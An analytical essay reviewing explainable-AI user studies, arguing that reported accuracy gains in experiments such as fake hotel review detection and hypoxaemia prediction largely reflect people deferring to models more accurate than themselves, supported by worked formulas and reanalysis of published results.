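# Why early explainable-AI gains reflected deference to models more accurate than their users

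## How the experiments work and how agreement alone can raise accuracy

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them. Much of it concerns AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. A judge deciding on bail may see an estimate of the risk that the defendant will reoffend, and a doctor may see the predicted chance that a patient will return to hospital. The person keeps the final say for legal or ethical reasons, or out of caution, and is expected to catch the AI's mistakes. Many researchers have argued that people would do this better if the AI explained its recommendations.

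In experiments in the late 2010s, people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations scored higher than people working alone, on tasks as different as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting low blood oxygen. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In all eight, the AI alone would have scored higher than the people it was helping.

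If an AI is right far more often than its users, anything that gets them to agree with it more often will tend to raise their scores, whether or not it helps them judge a single recommendation. Both a sound explanation and a worthless one that looked impressive would do this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) also questions whether explanations from an AI so much stronger than the person improved anyone's decision-making, or whether people simply came to trust the AI blindly.

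Explanations are worth using in hospitals and courts if they improve people's judgement. But if they only make people defer to the AI, the AI alone would have made better decisions in these experiments, and the same explanations would do harm if attached to a weaker AI.

### A typical experiment

The experimenter starts with items whose correct answers are known, such as product reviews to label as positive or negative, and a model makes a prediction for each one. The experimenter then recruits participants, often online crowd workers, and randomly assigns them to groups. One group works unaided, a second sees only the AI's recommendation (the prediction-only condition), and a third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Human-alone accuracy is the share of correct answers in the unaided group. Team accuracy is the share of correct final answers among people who see the recommendation,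 and AI-alone accuracy is the share the model gets right by itself. The accuracy gap is AI-alone accuracy minus human-alone accuracy on the same items.

In one such experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label beer reviews. Workers who labelled four out of six practice reviews correctly went on to label 50 more, one at a time and in the same order, and learned after each whether they had been right. Each condition had around 100 people. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for an accuracy above 90% or a dollar for an accuracy above 95%. The model scored 84% on these reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus just by copying it. The researchers had deliberately chosen reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone, which is called a matched-accuracy design. They excluded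 participants who spent less than two seconds on a typical review or gave every review the same label.

The group without explanations in that study saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, which is the AI's estimate of the probability that its recommendation is correct. Bansal and colleagues regarded this as a tougher baseline than a recommendation alone. Most models can produce such a score without extra work, and users can already use it to decide when to doubt the AI, so an explanation ought to provide some further benefit.

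Comparing people who received an AI's recommendation and an explanation with people who received no help measures the combined effect of both, and a recommendation from a very accurate AI is valuable on its own. To isolate what the explanation added, an experiment has to compare the first group with people who saw the same recommendation without the explanation.

There are two standards of success. Augmentation means that the team is more accurate than the human alone, regardless of the AI's accuracy. Complementary performance, sometimes called synergy, means that the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Suppose people score 51% alone, the AI scores 87% alone, and the team scores 75%. The team has achieved augmentation, with a gain of 24 percentage points over people alone, but not complementary performance, because it is still 12 points below the AI alone.

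Finally, experiments differ in when the advice appears. In a sequential design, the participant answers, sees the AI's recommendation, and answers again. In a concurrent design, the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the sequential design lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but people may stick with an answer they have already given, and many real decisions have no human-only stage.

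### What the explanations are and what they are for

The explanations in these studies are mostly local, meaning that each one accounts for a single recommendation, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. For text, explanations usually highlight words. The beer-review participants saw the words that had counted most towards the model's prediction, coloured to match the "positive" or "negative" button. A method called LIME picked the words by altering the input in small ways, measuring how the prediction changed, and fitting a simple model to the result. For tables of data, such as a defendant's age and number of prior arrests, the equivalent is a list of feature weights showing how far each entry pushed the prediction up or down. Bansal and colleagues used a third kind, short written arguments, for law-school admission questions, where coloured words could hardly show that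 two claims contradict each other.

All of these explanations are given in the hope that readers will notice when the reasons make no sense and distrust the recommendation. Suppose a review opens with praise and closes with a complaint, and the model labels it positive. If the highlights all fall on the opening sentence, an attentive reader can see that the model did not account for the ending and can overrule it. But as Bansal and colleagues observed of a similar example, the highlights may also draw a reader's eye straight to the opening, so that the reader never gets to the complaint.

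Before running the experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) described two ways explanations might affect how people respond to wrong advice. An explanation might help people reject the advice by showing that it breaks a basic rule of the task, or it might make them more likely to accept it because they take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. They predicted only that explanations would affect people's resistance to wrong advice, not whether they would increase or reduce it.

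### The arithmetic of deference

Simple arithmetic shows exactly how much agreement can raise accuracy. The calculation below is not taken from any of the papers, though published formulas come close to it.

Assume that a person ends up either keeping their own answer or taking the AI's. Let h be human-alone accuracy and a be AI-alone accuracy. Let b be the share of items on which only the AI is right, and c the share on which only the person is right. Items that both get right count towards both accuracies and cancel out, so

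b − c = a − h.

The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person gives up their own answer for the AI's. It may depend on who is right, so call it s1 when the AI is right and the person wrong, and s2 when the AI is wrong and the person right. The person starts at h, gains a correct answer on a share s1 of the b items, and loses one on a share s2 of the c items:

team accuracy = h + s1·b − s2·c.

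Now suppose that the person has no idea when to trust the AI and switches equally often whether it is right or wrong. This is indiscriminate deference. With s1 = s2 = s, the formula shrinks to

team accuracy = h + s(a − h).

A person who never switches to the model's answer scores their own accuracy, h, and one who always switches scores the model's accuracy, a. For people who switch some of the time, without regard to whether the model is right, expected accuracy increases linearly from h to a as they switch more often. A given increase in switching therefore raises accuracy in proportion to the gap between a and h.

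In a well-known experiment on fake hotel reviews, readers alone were roughly 51% accurate and the model was roughly 87% accurate. At those accuracies, someone who switches to the model's answer in 30% of disagreements scores 61.8%. If an explanation does nothing except raise that switching rate to 60%, they score 72.6%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points with no better judgement. If the person and the model are both 84% accurate, the same increase in switching adds nothing, because deferring introduces as many mistakes as it fixes, on average. If the model is only 70% accurate and the person 84%, the increase lowers the person's score by 4.2 points.

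How much good judgement could add in these cases depends on how often the person is right where the AI is wrong, which their accuracies alone don't determine. The simplest assumption is that the person and the AI make errors independently, so that c = h(1 − a) and b = a(1 − h).

| | Wide gap: h = 51%, a = 87% | Equal accuracy: h = a = 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.4% | 70.6% |
| Only the AI right (b) | 42.6% | 13.4% |
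| Only the person right (c) | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Both wrong | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Team accuracy, blind switching at 30% | 61.8% | 84.0% |
| Team accuracy, blind switching at 60% | 72.6% | 84.0% |
| Team accuracy, always siding with whoever is right | 93.6% | 97.4% |

A team can exceed the accuracy of its better partner by at most c, which is 6.6 points with the wide gap and 13.4 points at equal accuracy. In the wide-gap experiment, deferring to the better partner can therefore raise accuracy a lot, while teamwork can add little beyond that.

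Assuming that people's errors are independent of the AI's may overstate how much a team can improve on the AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that when an AI is much better than people, the people's errors are more likely to include all of the AI's. If they do, c is zero, and no explanation can make the team more accurate than the AI. If the person instead gets right everything that the AI gets wrong, the room for improvement grows to 13 points in the wide-gap case and 16 at equal accuracy.

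The formula also separates how much people defer from how well they choose. Write s for the overall switch rate across all disagreements where one side is right. Some rearranging gives

team accuracy = h + s(a − h) + (s1 − s2)·2bc/(b + c).

The middle term is the accuracy gain from deference, and the last is the gain from discrimination, meaning switching more readily when the AI is right. With the wide accuracy gap and independent errors, increasing overall switching by ten points raises accuracy by 3.6 points, while increasing the difference between s1 and s2 by ten points raises it by 1.1. When the AI and the user are equally accurate, the figures are 0 and 1.3. In the wide-gap setting, then, an experimenter who looks only at team accuracy is mostly measuring deference.

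An explanation can make people worse at telling good advice from bad and still raise their accuracy. In the wide-gap case, an explanation that raised acceptance of right advice by 5 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 30 points would still raise accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

### When the pair beats both partners

For an AI at least as accurate as the person, complementary performance means beating a. Setting the formula above a and replacing a − h with b − c leaves a short condition:

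c(1 − s2) > b(1 − s1).

The person is more accurate than the AI only if they rightly reject its answer more often than they wrongly reject it.

At equal accuracy b and c are the same, so the condition is s1 > s2, and any ability to tell right advice from wrong, however slight, puts the team ahead of both partners. With the wide gap and independent errors, b is more than six times c. A person who yields to wrong advice in 30% of cases would then have to accept the AI's correct advice in more than 89% of the cases where they had first thought otherwise. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would need to accept over 84%. Blind deference can never satisfy the condition when the AI is more accurate, because at best it copies the AI on everything and ties with it.

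Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the condition was not met. Liu and colleagues had tested static and interactive explanations with an AI that was right about 67.4% of the time. With static explanations, participants overrode wrong recommendations on 4.1% of items and right ones on 10.0%, which lowered accuracy to 61.5%. With interactive explanations, they overrode wrong recommendations on 2.7% of items and right ones on 9.4%, for an accuracy of 60.7%. Both groups followed the AI on well over 80% of items, and both would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

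### Published accounts of reliance

Many studies report the agreement rate, the share of items on which the person's final answer matches the AI's recommendation. This rate alone is a poor measure of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right on 66.7% of items and people who follow it on 66.7%. They score 100% if they override only its errors, but 33.3% if they override only its correct answers.

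Schoeffer and colleagues, who work with two-option tasks, built a fuller theory on this observation. Their closest counterpart to the deference formula describes people who follow right and wrong recommendations equally often. If A is the agreement rate, the expected accuracy of such people is

(1 − a) + (2a − 1)·A.

For a person who guesses at random before seeing the advice (h = 50%), this is the same line as h + s(a − h), but the two formulas differ for anyone with skill of their own. If a person scores 84% alone, ignores the AI, and makes errors independent of the AI's, their answers match the AI's 84% of the time when it is right and 16% of the time when it is wrong. Judged by agreement, they seem to be very good at telling good advice from bad, even though they didn't use the advice. The switch rates avoid this problem because they count only the cases in which the person and the AI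 first disagreed.

Their condition for complementarity is the one derived above, that overrides of wrong advice must outnumber overrides of right advice. They also warn that a person can beat the AI by luck. If an AI gets seven of ten items right and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random, overriding the other three, the person will beat the AI 18.3% of the time. One participant who beats the AI, or a better score than the AI's on one small set of items, is therefore weak evidence of complementarity.

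Schemmer and colleagues measure the switch rates directly, using a sequential design. Their "relative AI reliance" is s1, and their "relative self-reliance" is 1 − s2, the share of cases in which people keep a right answer despite wrong advice. They exclude items where the first answer matches the advice, because those items can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This also narrows the meaning of overreliance from accepting any wrong recommendation to giving up a right answer for a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same narrow definition.

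In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged 16 hotel reviews, picked so that the AI was right on exactly half. Highlighted words raised s1 from 29.6% to 38.9%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05), while s2 rose from 28.1% to 30.6%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI. That may be so, but failing to detect a change in s2 does not prove there was none, and a direct test of whether s1 rose by more than s2 would have been stronger evidence. Assisted accuracy with highlights was 56.3%, not significantly different from the 53.9% that the same people scored on their first answers.

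Results from other studies that measured reliance this way look more like plain deference. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave higher relative AI reliance than explanations listing feature weights, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In the notation used here, both s1 and s2 went up, though the estimates are very imprecise. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. However, the pull towards the AI's answer did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to distinguish the two.

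*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general treatment. It models a person choosing between the AI's answer and their own first answer, and defines reliance as the probability of taking the AI's answer when the two differ. In a two-option task, this is the overall switch rate. The paper then compares real participants with an ideal one who knows how the items, the answers and the truth are statistically related, and who always picks the answer with the higher expected score.

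Without looking at individual items, the ideal chooser can only follow whichever adviser is better overall, and scores the larger of h and a. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. By looking at each item, the ideal chooser can score higher, up to the rational benchmark. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that teamwork could add. It would equal c if the ideal chooser could always tell who was right, so the 6.6 and 13.4 points in the table are upper limits.

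Real participants can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, which causes a reliance loss, or by following it about as often as they should but on the wrong items, which causes a discrimination loss. To separate these, the researchers calculate what an ideal chooser would score if they had to switch as often as the participants did. For example, when the person and the AI are equally accurate, an ideal chooser sides with the AI in half of all disagreements. Someone who tosses a coin also does so in half but becomes no more accurate, so their shortfall is entirely a discrimination loss.

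When Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to the hotel-review experiment, the benchmark was only marginally above the baseline. They judged the design poorly suited to studying complementary performance because the AI consistently outperformed the people. A matched-accuracy experiment on law-school questions left plenty of room for improvement, but participants missed most of the possible gain because they were poor at telling when to rely on the AI, rather than because they relied on it too much overall.

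An explanation is computed from the item and the model's recommendation, so an ideal reasoner who already has both would learn nothing new from it. Explanations can therefore help real people only by making up for something they fail to notice or work out for themselves.

### What the formula leaves out

The rates from Schemmer and colleagues provide a reasonable check on the deference formula. Using those rates and assuming independent errors, the formula predicts an accuracy of 54.3% without highlights and 54.6% with them. The measured accuracies were 53.9% and 56.3%, so the first prediction is close and the second is nearly two points too low. The second gap could be due to errors that are not independent or to the way the study averaged its rates.

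Some people may also have changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, a case the formula excludes. An explanation might prompt this by drawing attention to a detail that both had misjudged. Highlighted words or a written argument may also improve a person's own thinking about an item, or teach them something they can use on later ones. Such gains would be real contributions of the explanation, but the formula would either count them as well-chosen switching or leave them out.

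Concurrent designs record no first answer, so researchers have to estimate the switch rates by comparing groups. Suppose that, on the items a two-option AI gets right, unaided people score 40% and assisted people 70%. The assisted group has gained 30 of the 60 points that the unaided group missed, so s1 is about one half. This estimate works only if the assisted people would have answered like the unaided ones without the AI, and someone who sees the recommendation first may never form an opinion of their own.

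Numerical estimates don't fit either, because a person guessing a house price can settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. If one guess was too high and the other too low, the compromise may be better than both, even if the person can't tell who was wrong.

When a question has more than two options, such as a law-school question with four choices, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. If the person then switches to the AI's answer, the agreement rate rises but accuracy does not change. The person can also switch to an answer that matches neither their first choice nor the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such answers when the first choice and the advice were the same, because they regard reaching the right answer from two wrong ones as collaboration rather than reliance. They acknowledge that this collaboration still counts towards complementary performance,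 and it is perhaps the outcome that advocates of explanation would most like to see.

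## Spotting fake hotel reviews with an AI far better than the readers

The 51% and 87% in the worked examples above come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019). The experiment is a good test of the deference account because Lai and Tan published agreement rates as well as accuracy and showed one group a deliberately meaningless explanation.

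The task was to decide whether a hotel review was genuine. Earlier researchers had assembled 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them real reviews from TripAdvisor and half written by crowd workers who imagined a stay. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of these and kept the other 320 for the experiment. A linear classifier gives each word a weight towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and adds the weights. Theirs labelled 87% of the 320 reviews correctly.

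Each condition had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged 20 reviews each, so every review received five judgments per condition. Workers first practised on three reviews and passed an attention check. They earned 5 cents per review and another 2 cents for each correct answer. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. Decades of research on lie detection had found similar accuracy.

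### What the explanations added

The main explanation was a heatmap that marked the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights. The colours did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the AI's answer. A second kind of explanation showed the genuine review and the deceptive review in the training data that were most similar to the one in question.

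Some groups saw an explanation without the AI's label, and their gains were small. Readers were significantly more accurate with the heatmap, or with a plainer version that showed all ten words in one colour, than with no help. Seeing similar reviews did not significantly improve accuracy. Even with the heatmap, readers scored well below the 61.9% that others achieved with only the label. Lai and Tan suspected that the small gain depended on the practice reviews. One of these was a fake that used the word "my" many times, and a worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

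Accuracy rose much further once readers could see the label:

| Condition | Accuracy | Difference from label only |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1% | −10.8 |
| Label only | 61.9% | |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | +7.8 |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | +10.6 |
| Label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | +12.7 |
| AI alone | 87.0% | +25.1 |

The label-only group is the prediction-only condition, so the 10.6 points are the heatmap's own effect. It is a large effect. But the highest score came from a group that saw no explanation at all, only a sentence about the AI's accuracy that was identical for every review. (The 74.6% that Bansal and colleagues list as this study's team accuracy is that group's score. The best group with an explanation was 14.5 points short of the AI, not 12.4.)

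### The random heatmap

Lai and Tan also gave one group the label with a heatmap that highlighted randomly chosen words. They measured how often participants agreed with the label, which they called trust. Agreement was 78.7% with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Both were significantly higher than with the label alone.

A real heatmap might raise agreement with the AI because readers see good reasons for the label, or because highlighted words look like evidence. Random highlights made people follow the AI more often, and they could only have done so by looking like evidence, because they contain no information about the review or about how the AI reached its answer.

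The real heatmap produced 5.3 points more agreement than the random one, a significant difference. Lai and Tan took this as a sign that the word weights gave readers something valuable, beyond a placebo effect. That may be true, but agreement is a poor measure of it. Random highlights will often fall on words like "the" and "was", which readers may find less convincing than "my" and "Chicago". A more convincing heatmap would raise agreement even if it didn't help readers spot the AI's mistakes.

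### Testing the deference account

The published figures allow a direct check, although Lai and Tan did not carry it out. For an AI that is right 87% of the time, the earlier formula for people who follow right and wrong recommendations equally often becomes, with t as the agreement rate,

accuracy = 0.13 + 0.74t.

With the real heatmap, t was 0.787, which gives an expected accuracy of 71.2%, against the observed 72.5%. The general deference formula, which allows for the readers' own very slight skill, gives about 71.5%. So a reader who agreed with the AI as often as these readers did, but had no idea when it was wrong, would have scored almost as well.

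A slight ability to tell the AI's right labels from its wrong ones would explain the remaining 1.3 points. An agreement rate of 78.7% and an accuracy of 72.5% together imply that readers agreed with about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. That gap of five or six points may be real, but it could easily be chance, because only about 208 of the group's 1,600 judgments involved a wrong label. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent puts the gap anywhere from zero to about 12 points, and even a 12-point gap would add less than 3 points of accuracy.

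Lai and Tan made this comparison themselves, splitting agreement by whether the AI was right. In all five groups that saw a label, readers agreed with right labels more often than with wrong ones. The difference was significant in only two groups, those who saw the AI's stated accuracy (p < 0.001) and those who saw the random heatmap (p = 0.015), and not in the group that saw the real heatmap. Lai and Tan concluded that people can to some extent tell when the machine is wrong. The overall pattern supports this, but the clearest evidence comes from readers who had no meaningful explanation. The results do not establish that the real heatmap made people worse at this than the random one, because significance in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

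The formula gives an accuracy of 67.3% for the random heatmap. Those readers favoured right labels over wrong ones, so their actual accuracy must have been somewhat higher. Random highlights therefore raised accuracy by at least 5.4 points over the label alone, about half the gain from the real heatmap. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses "behavioral value" to mean the effect of providing an explanation on people's decisions. Random highlights had a positive behavioural value in this experiment, so a positive value is not enough to show that anyone understood the AI better.

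The calculation can't show whether readers copied the label or reasoned from the highlighted words, because the label and the highlights came from the same model. A reader who studied the highlights, worked out that "my" suggests a fake, and judged the review accordingly would make many of the model's mistakes, and so would look in the data like someone who just copied the label. Similar agreement with right and wrong labels therefore rules out much skill at catching the AI's errors, but it doesn't prove that nobody was thinking about the evidence. The random heatmap, which contained nothing to reason from, and the small gains from the real heatmap when it appeared without a label both count against the idea that readers were reasoning from the highlights.

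### What happened when the stated accuracy was false

In other conditions, Lai and Tan kept the AI's labels the same but told readers its accuracy was about 70%, 60% or 50%. On a question with two answers, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, so readers who believed that figure should have ignored the labels. But readers told 50% followed the AI more often than those told nothing about its accuracy, and they scored significantly higher. Lai and Tan kept these results separate from the others and did not recommend lying to users.

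Adding the words "it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the 50% statement mostly undid this. Agreement fell by roughly 10% and accuracy by roughly 7%, which brought both back to about the level of the label alone. If those are percentage points, the formula predicts a 7.4-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy again followed agreement, this time when only a false claim about the AI changed. Readers who understood the claim that the AI was no better than a coin flip became less accurate because the claim was false.

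Some smaller findings also support this. Workers who saw the true accuracy statement scored highest among the nine main groups and finished fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes against about 11 overall. In the exit survey, people who found the hints useful were more accurate than those who didn't, and the difference was significant in three groups, including the one with random highlights. The survey counted the AI's label as a hint. For readers with random highlights, the label was the only useful hint, so those who found the hints useful were presumably the ones who followed it.

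Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the raw data and found that readers were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little of it. Simply deferring to the AI more often would have made them more accurate.

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a scheme in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Across four datasets with explained advice, the scheme usually did better than the advice. The only three cases where it clearly did worse came from the hotel reviews. When readers are this close to chance, asking a second one is little better than tossing a coin. By the deference formula, siding with the AI in half of all disagreements would give about 69% accuracy. Some groups with explanations beat 69%, but that is a low standard when the AI scores 87%.

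Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and compared the heatmap with the accuracy statement. They concluded that the two groups lost about the same amount by relying on the AI too little, but that readers with the accuracy statement were better at choosing when to follow it. This fits the split that Lai and Tan reported. It is slightly odd, because the accuracy statement is the same for every review and so can't indicate which labels are wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that it helped because it showed readers how the AI's labels relate to the truth, which a heatmap does not. Alternatively, readers who knew the AI was good may have followed it by default and overruled it only when a review gave them a strong reason to.

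### How Lai and Tan read their results

Lai and Tan openly linked deference to accuracy, writing that because the machine was so much better than unaided people, "higher levels of trust are correlated with higher levels of accuracy" in their experiments. They had predicted that explanations would make people follow the machine's label more. Their discussion of limitations notes that machines far outperform people on this task and that it is hard to know how far the results would generalise. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy noticed the same gap and tested a task with a narrower one.

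Their main interest, though, was what they called human agency. They arranged the conditions along a spectrum from full human control to full automation, and argued that moving towards automation improves accuracy but gives people less of a say. They thought full automation would be wrong for tasks like this one, since a government should not have the power to block information automatically. From that point of view, the heatmap was appealing because it achieved nearly the same accuracy as telling people outright that the machine was 87% accurate, which they thought put more pressure on people to agree.

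Whether the heatmap left readers with more agency is debatable. They followed the label about as often as readers who saw the accuracy statement, so they handed over about as many decisions. The accuracy statement gave readers a true and relevant reason to defer, whereas the heatmap raised agreement without giving one and would probably have done the same for a much worse classifier. However, the heatmap does direct attention to the text of the review, and it gives readers who disagree something specific to dispute.

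### Adding a tutorial

An obvious defense of explanations is that nobody had taught these readers how to use them. "Chicago" is one of the words that suggest a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. A reader who hasn't been told this learns little from seeing "Chicago" in dark blue. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, therefore gave people a tutorial before the test.

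One kind of tutorial listed rules from research papers, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room's layout. In another, workers practiced on ten reviews. After each guess, they saw the right answer, the AI's label and the ten most important words, now in green if they suggested a genuine review and red if they suggested a fake. The researchers ran three preregistered experiments on the same 1,600 reviews, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers divided among six conditions. The linear classifier scored 86.3% this time.

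In the first experiment, readers took a tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with no help. They scored around 60%, whichever tutorial they had taken. Only two tutorials, the list of rules and a set of randomly chosen practice reviews, gave significantly better results than no tutorial. About 90% of readers whose tutorial combined rules and practice reviews called it useful, even though they did not score significantly better than untrained readers (p = 0.10).

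In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and then had different amounts of help during the test. Single-colour highlights, like those of 2019, made no significant difference. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, even though readers did not see the AI's label. Adding the label, the rules and a statement of the AI's accuracy gave the best result, but not a significantly better one than red and green highlights alone. Bansal and colleagues list the study's accuracy as 54.6% for people alone, 86.3% for the AI and 74.0% for the team. The best accuracy was no higher than in 2019, but the two studies used separate samples, so the comparison is rough.

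Lai and colleagues concluded that the tutorial's main benefit was letting readers do as well with highlights as with the label, and so keep more control over the decision. A simpler explanation is that readers in the second experiment worked out the AI's answer from the colours. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the words, so a reader who compares the amounts of red and green can often work out its label. Lai and Tan had left out the direction of each word in 2019 for exactly this reason. Readers getting the answer from the colours would explain why showing them the label as well added little, and why highlights in one colour, which don't reveal the answer, did not help.

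The third experiment compared readers with and without practice reviews, again with no label during the test. It used highlights from the linear classifier and from BERT, a more accurate neural network (90.9%). Training helped with every kind of highlight, but readers did best with highlights from the linear classifier, worse with LIME's red and green highlights for BERT, and worst with single-colour highlights based on BERT's internal attention values. The researchers took this as evidence that simple models are easier to understand. The same order would also be expected if readers were using the colours to guess the AI's answer, because the linear classifier's colours come directly from its own calculation, LIME's colours are an approximation, and the attention highlights don't show which answer a word supports.

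The tutorials were also poorly suited to teaching people when to distrust the AI, because it happened to have labelled all ten practice reviews correctly. In the second experiment, readers agreed with right labels significantly more often than with wrong ones, which is clearer evidence that they could tell them apart than the heatmap gave in 2019. However, every reader in that experiment had taken the tutorial, so there is no way to tell whether the tutorial was responsible.

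Lai and colleagues found some hope in the individual scores. Among the 320 readers who had red and green highlights, with or without further help, 26 (8.1%) beat the AI on their own set of 20 reviews, compared with only 2 of the 480 readers in the first experiment. Some of the 26 were probably lucky. A reader who overrules this AI on a random 20% of reviews will beat it on about 3% of sets of 20, and one who overrules it on a random 10% will beat it on about 5%. At those rates, between 9 and 17 of the 320 readers would win by luck. A few of the others may have known when to overrule the AI, but 20 reviews each are too few to identify them.

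Readers had little to add because the AI's patterns held up well on the test reviews, which were a random sample from the same collection as the training reviews and covered the same 20 hotels. Lai and colleagues point out that people might contribute more where those patterns break down. In a review of a New York hotel, for example, a mention of Chicago could be a real guest's comparison, which a person would recognize but the classifier would not.

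They also suggest why researchers kept choosing tasks like this one. People who are already good at a task, such as recognising objects in photographs, hardly need an AI's help except to save time. An experimenter who wants to show that explanations help will therefore look for a task that people find hard and that a model can learn from recorded outcomes. The model is likely to be far more accurate than its users on such tasks.

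## The other early studies, from operating theatres to house prices

Models can outperform experienced specialists as well as crowd workers judging hotel reviews. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that warns anaesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall. The system predicted these falls better than five anaesthesiologists, whose own predictions improved a great deal with its help. Bansal and colleagues cite the paper among the studies that seemed, at first glance, to confirm the value of explanations.

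### Predicting low blood oxygen during surgery

Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can cause serious harm during an operation. Monitors show it only once it has begun, so doctors mostly react rather than prevent it. Lundberg and colleagues trained and tested their system, Prescience, on the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. It displays the patient's risk of hypoxaemia and the factors behind it, with those that raise the risk in purple and those that lower it in green. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, shallow breathing by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75, and everything else together by 1.2.

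The 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describes the test in detail. Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations in a web browser. In 198 tasks, they estimated the risk of hypoxaemia during an operation before it started. In another 523, they estimated the risk over the next five minutes of an operation under way. They gave their answers as multiples of the normal risk. Each doctor had Prescience's help on about half of the tasks, so no one judged the same case both with and without it.

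Lundberg and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case that ended in hypoxaemia than to a random case that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the estimates matters, so a doctor who doubled every estimate would have the same AUC.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
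|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the p-values came from resampling the cases, which does not account for variation between doctors.

When doctors had help, they always saw the risk score and the contributing factors together, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. The preprint's abstract attributes the improvement to risks shown "with contributing factors", but the score alone might have worked just as well.

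The doctors also had little chance of outperforming Prescience. Suppose that a doctor's estimates and Prescience's scores are both normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not hypoxaemia follows, and that their errors are independent. The best possible combination of the two would have an AUC of about 0.84 before the operation and 0.83 during it, only one or two points above Prescience alone. In reality, both were based on much the same records, which probably made the possible gain even smaller.

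Lundberg and colleagues noticed that the assisted doctors did slightly worse than Prescience, and concluded that when doctors move away from its estimate "they are more likely to be wrong than right". But the lower AUC only means that the departures did more harm than good on balance, since a few big mistakes could outweigh many small improvements. Even with an explanation, the five specialists did not, on the whole, know when to overrule the system.

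The published version kept the main claim. Bansal and colleagues, who cite it rather than the preprint, list the same three figures for real-time prediction. Both versions estimate that doctors who anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events could anticipate 30% with Prescience. The 15% is an assumption in the preprint. The researchers had picked test cases so that about half of the operations, and a third of the moments during operations, led to hypoxaemia.

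These explanations may be more useful for choosing treatment than for prediction. A doctor who sees only "2.4" has to work out what to change, but one who learns that shallow breathing is driving the risk can adjust the ventilator. By the preprint's estimate, about a fifth of the real-time prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls. The explanation could therefore be valuable even if it didn't improve the doctors' AUC. But the doctors were working from recordings and couldn't treat the patients, and Lundberg and colleagues say that trials during live operations are still needed.

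### The audit table

Bansal and colleagues put this study in a table with seven other results. Where a paper reported several experiments, they chose the one in which people and the AI were closest in performance, so they used the real-time figures from Lundberg and colleagues. The last column below, which is not in their table, gives the share of the performance gap between people and the AI that the team closed.

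| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | Team | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (2019) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews (2020) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Loan defaults | Normalised Brier score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | 68% |
| Low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
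| Fat content of meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |
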